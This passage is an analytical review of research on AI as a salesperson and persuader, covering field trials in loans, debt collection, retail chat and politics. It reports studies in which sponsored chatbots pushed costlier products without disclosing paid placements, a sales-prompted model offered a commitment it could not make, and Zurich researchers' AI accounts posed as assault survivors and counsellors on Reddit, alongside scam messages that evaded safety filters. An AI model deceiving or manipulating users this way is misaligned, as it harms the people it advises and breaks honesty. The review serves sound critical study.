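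*OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) describes how ChatGPT selects advertisements. A language model works out what a user wants over several turns of conversation, and the system then runs an auction and shows a sponsored placement. *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (OpenAI, 2026) announced a format that shows pictures of products with a "Learn more" button. These advertisements look more like the e-book experiment's chat placement than its active persuasion, because the AI helps decide who sees an advertisement but doesn't argue for the product.

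If the comparison holds, the advertisements should have a modest effect on each person who sees them. MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B* (2026) reported that advertising agencies complained on LinkedIn in late August that they weren't getting results from ChatGPT advertisements. Complaints on social media are poor evidence, and the advertising platform was only six months old. But the revenue figure isn't evidence that the advertisements work either, since companies often pay to try a new channel. A trial that randomly withheld the advertisements from some users would show whether they work.

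Getting a chatbot to argue for a sponsor would take little more than an instruction. The Capitol Forum's *An Old Fix for a New Kind of Salesman* describes how researchers at the University of Washington and Princeton tested the behaviour of models that have sponsors. In most cases the models recommended a more expensive sponsored product over an identical alternative, even at twice the price, and they failed to disclose paid placements. The test covered only the models' recommendations, so it doesn't show how many shoppers would have paid double.

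Tannenbaum gives a small example of how a sales instruction can lead to bad advice. A customer looking for an office said she might outgrow it in six months. A small OpenAI model told to act as a responsible sales representative recommended a 24-month contract because the monthly rent was lower, and offered to lock it in, which it could not do. With ordinary assistant instructions, the same model was indecisive but did not push the long contract. Tannenbaum compared only five such cases, and his firm has commercial ties to a specialised AI sales agent, which gives it an interest in showing that general chatbots sell badly.

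Chatbots use persuasive language even without a sponsor. In *Spontaneous Persuasion*, Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026) simulated thousands of everyday conversations and found at least one persuasive technique in 7,654 of 7,657 replies, compared with 63% of popular Reddit comments on the same topics. Their definition of persuasion is broad, and the most common technique was an appeal to logic, which is what most people want from advice. They did not measure whether anyone's choices changed. Still, users accustomed to getting reasons for everything may not notice when some of those reasons start to favour an advertiser.

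Advice can also favour some companies even when nobody has paid for promotion. ProMarket argues that conversational shopping tools shift attention from best sellers to established brands, which makes it harder for new and cheaper products to get noticed.

Shoppers could pay for advice that nobody else is paying to influence. Schleef (2026) tested this with ranked recommendations rather than a chatbot, letting people pay to replace a biased algorithm with a better one. The amount they would pay varied widely but was above zero on average. Schleef concludes that selling better recommendations may be a viable business, but that giving consumers control over algorithms is not a straightforward way to prevent abuse. At August's rate, advertisements earned OpenAI less than a dollar a year for each weekly user, so a small fee could replace that revenue if most users were willing to pay it, though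 those who weren't would still see advertisements.

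## Field experiments with real customers and borrowers

In the shopping experiments, researchers recruited the buyers and gave them the money to spend. Field experiments use a company's own customers, who spend their own money and can leave whenever they like. Researchers can also track what these customers do afterwards, such as whether they return a product or miss the next payment.

### Loan offers by telephone

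*Machines vs. Humans* (Luo, Tong and colleagues, 2019) is the best-known field comparison of AI and human sellers, though it is now mostly of historical interest. It analysed highly structured sales calls to more than 6,200 customers, in which a randomly assigned chatbot or human worker offered to renew a loan. When the chatbot did not disclose that it was a machine, it sold as much as proficient workers and about four times as much as inexperienced ones. Disclosure before the conversation reduced purchases by more than 79.7%.

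With disclosure, the chatbot therefore sold less than even the inexperienced workers. For every 10 sales an inexperienced worker made, the chatbot made about 40 from the same number of calls without disclosure, and about 8 with it.

The chatbot was equally competent whether or not customers were told it was a machine, so the fall in sales came from how they reacted to knowing. Customers who knew were curt, ended the call sooner and thought the caller less knowledgeable and less empathetic. Hang-ups did not explain the fall in sales. The fall was much larger than laboratory research on AI labels would suggest, but it was smaller when the disclosure came later in the call and among customers who had used AI before. Far more people have used AI now than in 2019.

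The machine tied with proficient workers, but the structured format limits what this result can show. Good salespeople ask questions, notice hesitation and change their approach, and a script leaves little room for this. The offer was also attractive, and customers could accept or refuse it within about a minute. The experiment shows that a machine could deliver a short pitch as well as a competent person when customers did not know it was a machine.

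### Collecting overdue debts

Debt collection is a harder test because it asks people to give up money they would rather keep. In *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied telephone calls to borrowers who were late with a payment to a large Chinese online lender. Like a salesperson, a debt collector has to answer objections and get the other person to commit to something.

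The lender used both AI and human callers, and two of its practices allow a comparison. AI permanently handled nearly all repeat cases with 300 yuan (about $42) or less left to repay, while human callers took over larger debts by the sixth day. Someone who owes 299 yuan is much like someone who owes 301, so a sudden difference in repayment at the cutoff is probably due to the caller. Economists call this method a regression discontinuity design.

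The lender also ran a randomised experiment on larger debts. Each month it took a random tenth of the borrowers who had fallen behind for the second time and split them into two equal groups. People made all the calls to one group. AI called the other group for four days, and then people took over.

The table shows how much less the lender collected when it used AI, in percentage points of the overdue payment. Choi and colleagues discounted later payments because money that arrives late is worth less to a lender.

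| Days overdue | Small debts that AI kept | Larger debts that people took over on day 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 9 |
| 5 | | 12 |
| 10 | | 2 |
| 30 | 9 | 0.8 |
| 360 | 5 | 0.7 |

AI did clearly worse in both comparisons. The figure for small debts on day 2 probably understates the difference, because AI also made most of the early calls to borrowers just above the cutoff. The gap narrowed somewhat after the first month, perhaps because AI kept calling almost twice a day while the human callers called less often.

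Once human callers took over the larger debts, they recovered most of the loss, but never all of it. A year later, borrowers whom AI had called for just four days had repaid about 1% less of the original late payment. They were also one to two percentage points more likely to be late with each of their next 12 monthly payments.

Choi and colleagues suspect that a call from a machine alienates people from the company. To test this, they looked at borrowers whose first call was from a person but was less effective, because it came at a weekend or from a junior caller. These borrowers also repaid less at first, but they caught up within days. This supports the view that AI calls do unusual damage, but it isn't conclusive. The less effective human calls brought in only 1.1 to 1.5 points less on the first day, while AI calls brought in 9 points less, so an equally ineffective human caller might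 also have done lasting harm.

### Why borrowers paid the human callers

On the first call they answered, borrowers were 21 percentage points less likely to promise to pay if the caller was an AI rather than a human, and 18 points less likely to pay that day. They did not hang up on the AI any faster, but their conversations with it averaged 28 seconds, compared with 47 with a human.

Borrowers who promised a human caller that they would pay were 20 percentage points more likely to do so by the end of the day than those who promised AI, even though the human callers also accepted promises to pay the next day. A natural explanation is that promises to people are more binding, but the comparison can't prove this because borrowers chose whether to make a promise.

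Human callers also called 29% more often than AI on the first day, and later they were much more likely to ring a borrower's "emergency contacts", such as parents and colleagues. In April 2022 the lender stopped all callers from ringing these contacts before the fifth day. AI's shortfall by day 4 was 13.3 points before the change and 9.4 points after it. Embarrassing borrowers in front of these contacts may therefore explain some of the human callers' early advantage, but most of the gap remained without this tactic, and the lender was also improving its AI during this period.

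### Whether the result applies to current AI

The AI in these calls had little in common with a current language model. The lender introduced its AI callers in 2018, and the cases date from 2021 and 2022. The software sorted each reply into one of seven categories, such as agreeing to pay, asking for more time or denying the debt, and then used a matching script. If the reply fitted none of them, the software moved to its closing words. Its synthetic voice was easy to recognise, which in effect told borrowers they were talking to a machine. Disclosing the same fact hurt the chatbot's results in the loan experiment.

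The AI's short, rigid calls are poor evidence about today's systems, because a current voice model could hold a longer conversation and respond to an unusual excuse. The lender had already upgraded its AI five times, and the most effective upgrade raised collections over the first five days by 3 points, about a quarter of the gap.

Better conversation may not make borrowers' promises to an AI any stronger. People dislike breaking a promise to a person partly because that person will think badly of them, and making an AI more fluent doesn't necessarily change that. *AI in Debt Collection* (Goetze, Clajus and Stricker, 2026) reports an experiment in which 3,514 people in Europe read a scripted call between a debtor and either a human or an AI assistant. Readers reported more stigma with the human (2.40 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.09 for the AI), although they trusted the information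 equally. They also rated the human as slightly fairer and were slightly more willing to return a favour. The study measured reactions to a written script rather than repayments, and two of its three authors work for a debt-collection company. But the results fit the explanation that people find a human caller harder to refuse because they feel judged.

If so, AI's disadvantage should be largest when a seller relies on guilt or obligation. A customer who has taken up a car dealer's whole afternoon may feel she owes him something, but few people would feel that way about a chatbot. The disadvantage should be smaller when a customer only wants to know whether a sofa fits through the door, because she has no sense of obligation for a seller to exploit.

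### Answering questions in an online shop

*Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (Fang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reports seven experiments with language models at a large online retailer that sells across borders. One experiment, in September and October 2023, covered 44,614 customers who contacted the retailer before making a purchase. Some got a chatbot, and others got an automatic message that no customer service was available.

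The chatbot raised sales by 16.3%. The share of people who bought something rose from about 6.0% to 7.3%, while average order size did not detectably change. This is a large effect for a shop, but it measures the value of getting an answer compared with getting none. The automatic message may also have annoyed some customers into leaving, which would make the chatbot look better.

The retailer also sent some customers to human agents, and this comparison is more relevant to how AI ranks against people:

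| Service before purchase | Sales compared with no service | Sales compared with human agents |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot alone | +16.3% | +3.7% (could easily be chance) |
| Chatbot, with people taking over unresolved questions | +25.0% | +11.5% (borderline) |

About 7.4% of the chatbot's customers bought something, compared with 7.5% of the human agents' customers. Based on the published standard errors, the 95% confidence interval for the chatbot's sales runs from roughly 6% below the human agents' sales to 14% above them. So even with tens of thousands of customers, the experiment can't rule out a modest lead for either side.

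The human agents were also not expert sellers. The retailer normally reserved its limited staff for problems after a purchase, because it considered questions before a purchase less urgent. The chatbot was at a similar disadvantage because it ran on a 2023 model. In this experiment, an early language model sold about as well as customer-service staff who answered the same kinds of questions.

Combining a chatbot with people looks the most promising, although the interval for its lead over people alone just includes zero. A chatbot can answer routine delivery questions immediately, in any language, and leave people more time for questions it can't resolve.

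Customers who used the chatbot did not return more products, and their ratings were, if anything, slightly better. This is some evidence that the chatbot did not win sales by misleading people. But the retailer did not share the conversations, so Fang and colleagues could not check what the chatbot told customers. One of the five authors worked for the retailer, and two others consulted for it.

### Where AI copywriting helped

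Three of the retailer's other experiments used AI to reach customers and describe products. In one, placing AI-written product descriptions above the human ones raised sales by 2.1%. In the English-language part of that experiment, sales rose by 6.5% for products whose original descriptions had fifty words or fewer, and showed no detectable change for products with longer ones. The AI seems to have helped mainly by supplying product information that people had not written.

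AI's advantage in writing phone notifications to customers was variety. Staff had written about 2,000 messages for millions of people, while the AI wrote nearly 2.7 million messages. The share of people who bought something rose by 3%, from a very low base, even though only about 40% of the group assigned to AI messages received one.

AI did worse when it replaced writing that people had already tuned for the purpose. When it rewrote the titles of products advertised on Google, views fell by 7.7% and clicks by 10.3%. In one example, it removed "New Arrival" from the start of a title for sunglasses. Fang and colleagues suggest that the AI lacked training in this kind of advertising, and that Google's system may have given AI-written titles less prominence. A newer model might well avoid the first problem. But the 16.3% gain came from a part of the business with no existing selling, and these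 experiments suggest that a company's gain from AI depends heavily on how good its existing selling is.

### Livestreams and matchmaking

AI has done worse in sales where the seller has to hold attention or build trust. In livestream shopping, a presenter shows products on live video while viewers buy them. AI presenters sold less than human ones and barely more than a stream with no presenter, according to UBC News' *AI salespeople aren't better than humans… yet* (2025), which describes research from the University of British Columbia and elsewhere.

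*AI-Powered Digital Streamers in Online Retail* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) estimates the effect of AI presenters on sales using a quasi-experiment. The researchers did not randomly assign the groups they compared, so other differences between the streams could explain part of the result. They then ran a randomised experiment on ways to improve the AI presenters, so they evidently did not regard the weak performance as permanent.

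The result is less surprising than AI's victories over champion debaters make it seem, because an AI presenter can't benefit from typing quickly and has to keep the attention of viewers who may be waiting for the next product.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Criterion Validity of LLM-as-Judge for Business Outcomes in Conversational Commerce*, describe an AI consultant that sold matchmaking services in China to parents of unmarried adults. A subscription cost between 469 and 1,688 yuan. The AI reached the closing stage in 72% of the conversations they analysed, but the customer never reached the level of trust the researchers considered necessary for a sale. It is easy to automate asking for the sale, but an AI may lose customers by asking before they are ready.

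Their pilot's sales rates, 60% for human conversations and zero for the AI's, are useless for comparing skill because the researchers took the human conversations from completed sales. Only about 0.5% of all the company's human conversations led to a purchase.

Their analysis of 60 human conversations is more useful. Sellers who learned more about the customer's needs, and who judged better when to press and when to wait, were more likely to make the sale. Remembering what the customer had said earlier showed no association with success. Good memory is one of AI's more obvious advantages over people, so this is a small reason not to assume that it will raise sales. However, 60 conversations are too few to rule out a modest benefit.

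### A trained sales agent on 100 websites

*Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) reports the largest trial covered here of a recent AI seller. It tested Javo, a chatbot that Tannenbaum's own company sells and trained on 4.6 million commercial conversations. Between May and September 2026, 100 websites randomly assigned 14.8 million visitors to Javo, to a frontier model (GPT-5.2), to no chatbot or, on some sites, to human staff. The sites included clothes shops, hotels, language schools and financial advisers. The paper also covers tests with simulated customers.

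At twenty of the sites, 59 people answered live chat, and they had typically been in the job for about two years. Among visitors who used the chat, 11.26% of those Javo served bought, booked or became a qualified lead, compared with 11.20% of those the human staff served. Javo's rate was 0.5% higher in relative terms, with a confidence interval from 5.0% lower to 6.0% higher. Customers were equally satisfied with both.

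A conversation with Javo cost $0.06, or 1.8% of the $3.40 cost of one with a member of staff. That works out at about $0.53 per sale for Javo and $30 for the staff, not counting the cost of developing Javo. The Chinese lender's debt-collection AI was also far cheaper to run than human collectors, but it collected so much less that it was less profitable on all but small debts, where it was equally profitable.

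Javo also told visitors that it was an AI, as the law increasingly requires. If disclosure still cut sales by four-fifths, a tie with human staff would be almost impossible. But someone who opens a chat window to ask about a hotel room may mind a machine much less than someone who gets an unexpected sales call, so the result doesn't show that disclosure has stopped hurting telephone sales.

### Reasons for caution about the result

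Tannenbaum is the founder and chief executive of the company that operates Javo, and many of the websites came through his network of clients and agencies. He does not claim to have registered the study or obtained independent statistical review or outside ethics approval, yet an appendix is titled "Deviations from the Registered Plan". Without a public plan from before the trial, readers can't check whether he chose the measures or the rules for success after seeing the data.

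The protocol and the abstract give different versions of one of those rules. To count as no worse than people, Javo's conversion rate had to be no more than a set margin below theirs, even at the bottom of the confidence interval. That margin is 10% in the protocol and 7% in the abstract. Javo passes either way, since the interval goes down only to 5%, but registration is meant to prevent this kind of discrepancy.

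The comparison also covers only people who chose to chat. Visitors saw either an AI greeting or a staff member's first name before they wrote anything, so those who chatted with the AI may have differed from the start from those who chatted with staff. An intention-to-treat analysis would avoid this problem by comparing everyone assigned to the AI or to staff, whether or not they chatted. Tannenbaum planned one as a check, but it doesn't appear in the text of the results.

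Javo increased revenue per visitor by 10.0% compared with no chatbot, and by 16.9% compared with GPT-5.2. Together, these figures imply that GPT-5.2 would have lowered revenue per visitor by about 6% compared with no chatbot (1.10 ÷ 1.169 ≈ 0.94).

Dividing averages over many websites gives only a rough estimate, and the uncertainty in the two figures allows anything from a loss of about 12% to no loss. A bad chatbot could drive customers away. It would still be odd for a 2026 frontier model to reduce sales when a 2023 chatbot raised them at the online retailer, even allowing for the retailer's weaker comparison with an automatic message. The trial's data allow a direct comparison of GPT-5.2 with no chatbot, but the paper doesn't report it.

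The 16.9% also seems too large for the number of people who chatted. Javo and GPT-5.2 looked identical until a visitor sent a message, and only 8% of visitors did, so the whole difference in revenue has to come from them. Javo's conversion rate among these people was 21.6% higher. Tannenbaum planned the trial assuming that 2.2% of all visitors would buy, and that 8% of those who chatted would. On those assumptions, people who chatted make up 0.08 × 0.08 ÷ 0.022 = 29% of buyers, and selling to 21.6% more of the people who chatted would raise total sales by about 6%.

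Getting from there to 16.9% would require either that the people who chatted produced nearly four-fifths of all revenue or that Javo's customers placed much larger orders. Neither is impossible, but the paper doesn't explain the gap. The claim that Javo beats frontier models therefore deserves much less confidence than its narrow interval suggests.

The finding that the AI did as well as human staff is more believable, partly because it agrees with the result at the online retailer, where the researchers had weaker commercial ties and used a different AI. A company that wanted to exaggerate would also probably have preferred to report that the AI did better than the staff.

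### Frontier models as sellers

Taken at face value, the trial suggests that the laboratory results may not carry over to sales. If Javo only ties with human staff and sells 21.6% more than GPT-5.2, then GPT-5.2 sells about 17% less than ordinary chat staff, even though models of the same generation out-persuaded champion debaters. The 17% figure is rough because the two comparisons cover different sets of websites.

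One explanation is that general chatbots advise customers without trying to close the sale. In Tannenbaum's trial, Javo proposed a concrete next step in 88% of conversations, compared with 78% for human staff and 68% for GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2 was also less likely to ask about the customer's needs before recommending anything. It did so in 61% of conversations, compared with about 80% for both Javo and the staff.

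Older conversations show the same pattern. In *ChatGPT Can't Sell*, Tannenbaum examined 56 first replies from ChatGPT-type models to people who said they wanted to buy something. Of these replies, 43% used the language of recommendation, but none contained a phrase such as "book a demo" or "add to cart". This was reasonable, because the models usually had no shop to sell from.

If this explanation is right, the weakness should be easy to fix, since companies can train or instruct a model to ask more questions and propose a next step. GPT-5.2 had a page of sales advice from a professional trainer, which evidently was not enough. But nobody randomly varied these behaviours, and Tannenbaum writes in the later paper that the trial doesn't identify the mechanism. GPT-5.2 is also no longer a leading model.

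### Trials of newer voice systems

Recent independent trials have tested AI on the telephone in jobs close to selling. In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) ran a field experiment on automated job interviews. Applicants interviewed by AI were 12% more likely to receive an offer, and more of them started and stayed in the job. The AI's interviews were more consistent and gathered more information relevant to the hiring decision. This makes it more plausible that current voice AI could find out what a customer needs, which the old debt-collection software did very badly. But an interviewer doesn't have to persuade anyone to spend money, and applicants have a strong reason to stay on the line.

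A University of Cologne trial, *Justification for AI Use* (2025), is closer to the loan experiment. The researchers planned to run it during a company's ordinary outgoing calls, in which an AI voice system handles the whole conversation unless it has to transfer the customer to a person. They wanted to test whether a small change to the opening sentence keeps customers engaged. The results could show whether companies can soften the reaction to a machine caller, but not how AI compares with salespeople, because the trial only compares AI calls with each other.

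### Which people the AI had to beat

Each experiment chose its human sellers from whoever was doing the job:

| Experiment | Type of AI | Human sellers | AI's result against them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | Structured telephone chatbot, undisclosed | Proficient workers | Equal |
| Luo and colleagues | The same | Inexperienced workers | About four times the sales |
| Choi and colleagues | Scripted caller with a synthetic voice | A lender's working debt collectors | Clearly worse |
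| Fang and colleagues | 2023 chatbot | Customer-service agents | No detectable difference |
| Liu, Wang and colleagues | AI presenter on video | Human livestream presenters | Worse |
| Tannenbaum | 2026 chatbot trained on sales conversations | 59 ordinary chat staff | No detectable difference |

Most of these people rank near the median professional on Linch's ladder, and the inexperienced workers rank below that level. The proficient workers may rank somewhat above it, but they had to follow a structured call. None of the experiments picked out the best sellers and measured them again on new customers.

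The choice of human comparison group matters more when sellers differ widely in performance. In debt collection, new callers brought in only about one percentage point less on the first day than experienced ones, so a stronger human team would have made AI look slightly worse without changing the conclusion. In the loan calls, AI tied with one group of human callers and beat another by a factor of four. If the best live-chat sellers convert 14% of customers and typical staff convert 11.2%, then Javo, which tied with typical staff, is about 20% behind the best.

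Companies could use their existing records to compare their best salespeople with an AI. Tannenbaum's 59 staff had at most about 52,000 conversations between them. A researcher could pick the top six based on results from the first half of the trial, then compare them with Javo in the second half. Those six would have had roughly 2,700 conversations in the second half, enough to distinguish a 14% sales rate from an 11% one but not to detect a lead of half a percentage point.

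## Observed persuasion in campaigns, online forums and fraud

A company's trial covers only the AI seller the company agrees to test. If AI that persuades better than the best people were already in wide use, its effects should also be visible outside such trials. Candidates who used it would do better than their polls predicted, campaigns would stop paying human canvassers, and fraudsters would use AI instead of people to deceive their victims. Looking for these effects is less rigorous than running an experiment because there is no control group. But campaigns and criminals have more to gain from persuading people than laboratory participants do, and criminals ignore the rules.

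### The 2026 American midterms

Tadepalli argues that AI's success at persuasion in the laboratory has not carried over to real politics. Campaigns in the 2026 midterm elections spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, about 90% of it by Republicans. If the advertisements had changed many minds, Republicans should have done better than their polls predicted, but the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

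This evidence is weaker than it seems. Polls go wrong for many reasons, and a four-point error in one direction could easily hide a one-point AI effect in the other. AI-generated advertisements are also very different from the conversations in which AI beat experts in experiments, and there is no particular reason to expect a video to persuade better because AI made it.

A few campaigns used chatbots to text voters. In one, only 1.7% of targeted voters replied, and between 10% and 20% of those stayed engaged for an hour or more. For every 100,000 voters texted, that is 1,700 replies and 170 to 340 conversations of at least an hour. Suppose the chatbot raised support by ten percentage points among everyone who replied, which would be an excellent result. The campaign would gain 170 supporters, or 0.17% of the voters it texted, which is too few for any poll to detect. An AI could therefore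 be more persuasive than any human canvasser without visibly changing an election, if so few voters reply.

Tadepalli attributes the gap to experiments making persuasion unusually easy. Participants have agreed to listen, probably don't hold their views very strongly, and treat the AI as a trustworthy source. This seems right, so the missing swing is evidence about reach more than about skill in conversation.

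Campaigns may also have been slow to adopt AI persuasion. The draft that showed AI beating debaters and canvassers came out in June 2026, five months before the vote, which left little time to build a campaign around it. If slow adoption is the main reason, AI persuasion should be much easier to see in the next election, but better models won't make much difference if the main reason is attention.

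### The price of a conversation

Simon expects the difficulty of getting people's attention to limit AI's influence for the foreseeable future, even though persuasion has become very cheap. He cites a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues, which estimates that, including the cost of reaching people, AI costs $48 to $74 per voter persuaded, compared with $100 for conventional campaigning.

The estimate for AI comes partly from advertisements on Meta's platforms. When Chen and colleagues invited people to chat without offering payment, $199.74 of advertising produced 55 conversations. When they offered a dollar, 1.2% of the people who saw the advertisement wrote at least one message, and just under 0.9% wrote two or more. They ran the advertisements as a university, which may have helped because people tend to answer universities more readily than other organisations.

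The comparison with conventional campaigning rests on assumptions that favor AI. Chen and colleagues asked 12 experts how much of a video advertisement's effect in a survey would survive in the real world, where people pay less attention. The median answer was 14%, but the $100 figure uses the lowest answer, 1%. The comparison assumes that the AI conversations keep their full effect. With the median answer, a video would cost about $7 per persuaded voter, and AI conversations with people recruited through Meta would cost seven to ten times as much.

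It is fair to treat the chatbot and the advertisement somewhat differently, because people who choose to type to a chatbot are paying attention to it. But Chen and colleagues found that people who came from Meta were less engaged than their survey participants, so counting the chatbot's full effect is probably too optimistic. They acknowledge both problems. The claim that AI is already the cheaper persuader therefore depends mostly on how much one discounts the advertisement's effect.

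### Political texting

AI seems better suited to text messages than to advertisements, because texts cost little to send and voters can reply immediately. NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026) describes companies that train bots to sound like a candidate and hold personalised conversations with thousands of voters at once. The bots also record what each voter wants, which the campaign can use in later messages. KSL's *Political campaigns are using AI to talk you into voting for candidates* reports that one company, Convos, bases its chatbots on a candidate's website, past remarks and talking points, and that voters can keep texting them questions until the campaign ends.

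Some people in the political texting business told NPR that AI will be revolutionary, while others consider political texts an annoying tool of limited use that AI won't improve.

The most detailed results come from companies with a commercial interest in them. The trade site CMOtech reports the companies' figures for one campaign focused on Washington, which sent nearly 71,000 texts and had a 2% response rate. Nearly 14% of those who "engaged" became donors, and the campaign received 115 contributions, or about one for every 620 texts. These figures are consistent only if about 820 people engaged, fewer than the roughly 1,400 who responded.

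The 14% donation rate in conversations probably overstates the AI's persuasiveness, because the people who reply to a political text are probably the keenest supporters. Some would have given anyway, and there was no control group to show how many. The response rate is also weak evidence against AI, because people decide whether to answer after reading the first message, before the AI can show any skill in conversation. A human texter might have done no better. Texts of all kinds seem to have small effects, since Northeastern University's *Political texts can boost voter turnout, but only slightly, study finds* reports only a slight increase in voting.

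CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes campaigns experimenting with AI texts to hear from more voters, and only sometimes to persuade them.

### People who start the conversation themselves

The best reply to Simon is that many people already bring their questions to a chatbot. In *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, McQue (2026) cites a Pew survey in which about half of American adults used chatbots and 42% of those users used them to search for information. She reports that chatbots have got voting facts wrong and recommended candidates.

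Chatbots receive an estimated 650,000 questions about politics each week, according to research commissioned by Orchestra, a Democratic-aligned public relations firm, and reported in NOTUS's *Democrats Are Getting Some Answers to Their Chatbot Problems*. If all of them came from Americans, that would be about one question a week for every 200 users, so politics is a small part of what people ask about. But Chen and colleagues' advertisement, which offered people a dollar to start a conversation, would have had to reach about 73 million people every week to start as many conversations.

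So getting people's attention is a much bigger obstacle for an outside campaign than for the company that runs a popular assistant. When a chatbot recommends a candidate to someone who asks, that isn't necessarily an attempt to persuade. The reports show that a developer has the opportunity to influence users this way, but they give no evidence that the chatbot's developer wanted that answer.

Shops are somewhere between these cases, since their visitors have at least chosen to come. On the 100 websites that tested the sales chatbot Javo, 8% of visitors sent a message, several times the share of recipients who replied to political texts.

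### Whether current models are under-used

Linch estimates, with moderate uncertainty, that AI is more persuasive than the median person but less persuasive than the median professional. He gives more weight to AI's apparent lack of impact in the world than to the experiments. Because he defines persuasion so broadly, his estimate is compatible with AI outperforming champion debaters in typed argument.

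Linch also says the estimate might be too low because both experiments and real users may get less out of the models than they are capable of. The evidence is two tests based on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. OpenAI had GPT-4o write arguments like those on the forum and paid contractors to rate them. The ratings put the model at about the 78th percentile of human writers. When University of Zurich researchers secretly posted AI comments on the forum, the AI reached about the 98th percentile.

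The gap between the two results is only weak evidence that OpenAI's test failed to use the model's full ability. OpenAI's contractors judged how persuasive an argument seemed, while the Zurich test counted forum users who said an argument had changed their view. Chen and colleagues criticise OpenAI's method because ratings of persuasiveness rarely match actual changes in opinion. The Zurich team also used three models, not just GPT-4o, and their accounts told lies that a company would not normally allow in its own tests.

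### The covert experiment on Reddit

On r/ChangeMyView, a person who changes their mind awards a "delta" to the comment responsible. From November 2024 to March 2025, the Zurich team's AI accounts commented on 1,061 posts without telling anyone that an AI had written the comments. The team's own summary, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), gives results for three versions of the AI:

| Who wrote the comments | Share that won a delta (95% confidence interval) | Regular users with a lower share | "Experts" with a lower share |
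|---|---|---|---|
| AI with personal information about the poster | 18.0% (13 to 25) | 99.4% | 98.2% |
| AI without personal information | 16.8% (12 to 23) | 98.7% | 96.5% |
| AI trained on comments that had won deltas | 9.0% (5 to 14) | 88.9% | 75.4% |
| Human users | 2.7% (2 to 3) | | |

Personal information made no clear difference, as in the larger experiments on political persuasion. Training the AI to imitate successful human comments seems to have made it less persuasive, which is weak evidence that AI doesn't persuade by copying what good human persuaders do.

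The 98th percentile is hard to interpret, partly because two different results round to it. It could be the rank of the AI without personal information among all regular users, or the rank of the AI with personal information among experts. Regular users had posted at least 30 comments in the year before the experiment, and experts had also won at least 30 deltas before that year began.

The regular users may also have commented just for fun or to show off, and nobody paid them to win deltas. Outperforming 98% of them therefore does not show that the AI would outperform 98% of people who persuade for a living. The choice of posts also gave the AI an advantage, because the team chose only those it could answer without knowledge of recent events, while people commented on whatever they liked. The AI also replied quickly, although the team reports that this did not explain its lead.

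The team then excluded every post whose author later deleted it, which left 478 of the original 1,061. People who delete a post may differ from those who leave it up, and it is unclear from the summary whether the human figure also excludes deleted posts. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* gives a broader count of 137 deltas from 1,783 comments, or 7.7%. That count presumably includes follow-up comments in the same discussions, which should lower the rate, but it is still nearly three times the human rate.

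The most serious problem with the comparison is that the AI lied about who it was. Its accounts posed as a male survivor of sexual assault, a trauma counsellor, a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter and a former surrogate mother, among others. Claims of personal experience can be very persuasive, and an honest human commenter can make only true ones. The experiment therefore measured a mixture of persuasion and manipulation. Linch considers it more realistic because of the lying, since people who use AI to cause harm will lie too. This is a good argument about fraud, but the lying makes the result a poor guide to what a law-abiding seller could achieve.

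A delta also differs from a sale because it costs nothing to give and because people who post on the forum have invited others to change their minds. Nobody checked whether they still held the new view a month later.

### Why people condemned the study

The Zurich team did not ask for the users' consent, and contacted the forum's moderators only after collecting the data. The forum bans undisclosed AI comments. The moderators called the experiment "unauthorized" and objected that the AI had inferred people's age, ethnicity and politics from their earlier posts. They also said the team had begun personalising its comments without a further ethics review.

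Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) quotes Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, calling the experiment "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen". Sara Gilbert of Cornell University argued that the experiment had harmed the forum because users can no longer trust that they are arguing with people.

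The researchers apologised for breaking the rules but argued that the subject's importance justified it and that telling users would have made the study impossible. The same is true of many deceptive experiments, but it doesn't explain why the researchers could not have asked the moderators. The university's ethics commission formally warned the lead researcher, but it judged the risks minimal and thought suppressing the results would be disproportionate.

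Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "improper and highly unethical" and said the company was considering legal action, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. The researchers then decided not to publish, and told Research Live that they had permanently stopped using the data (*Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*). Other researchers will therefore probably never be able to check the most striking result on AI persuasion outside the laboratory.

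### Hidden use and reports of misuse

The experiment does support one reply to Tadepalli, that covert AI persuasion is hard to notice. According to the team, no forum user ever suggested that an AI had written the comments. Reddit's systems may have done better, since a spokesperson told Research Live that the platform identified most of the accounts.

AI developers can see misuse that the public can't. Since 2024, OpenAI has published reports on influence operations from Russia, China and Iran that used ChatGPT. Tadepalli notes that none of the five operations in the first report scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such operations spread. Many got no replies from other people, so they used ChatGPT to write replies to their own posts.

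Like the campaign texts, these operations failed to find an audience, so they provide little evidence of how persuasive their messages would have been to someone who read them. The first report also concerns models that are now well over two years old. OpenAI can report only the operations it catches, which may leave out the most skilful operators. But hidden success could explain away any lack of evidence, so this possibility deserves weight only where there are independent signs of hidden use.

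In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) studied romance-baiting scams, in which criminals build a friendship or romance by text over weeks and then talk the victim into a fake investment. They interviewed 145 former workers in these operations in Southeast Asia, mostly trafficking survivors forced to take part. The researchers began asking about AI in late 2024, and all 34 people interviewed from then on reported daily use of ChatGPT.

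The workers used AI to translate, polish their tone and draft replies. Victims would have had no reason to see this as AI persuasion, because a person was still sending the messages. Three widely used safety filters flagged none of the scam conversations they were tested on, probably because each friendly message looks harmless on its own.

Gressel and colleagues cite estimates that criminals laundered more than $75 billion in stolen cryptocurrency through scam-linked accounts over four years. That total doesn't measure how much AI helped, because losses also depend on how many people the gangs contact and how much money victims have. ChatGPT also became central to the gangs' writing only in 2024.

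### Seven days of conversation

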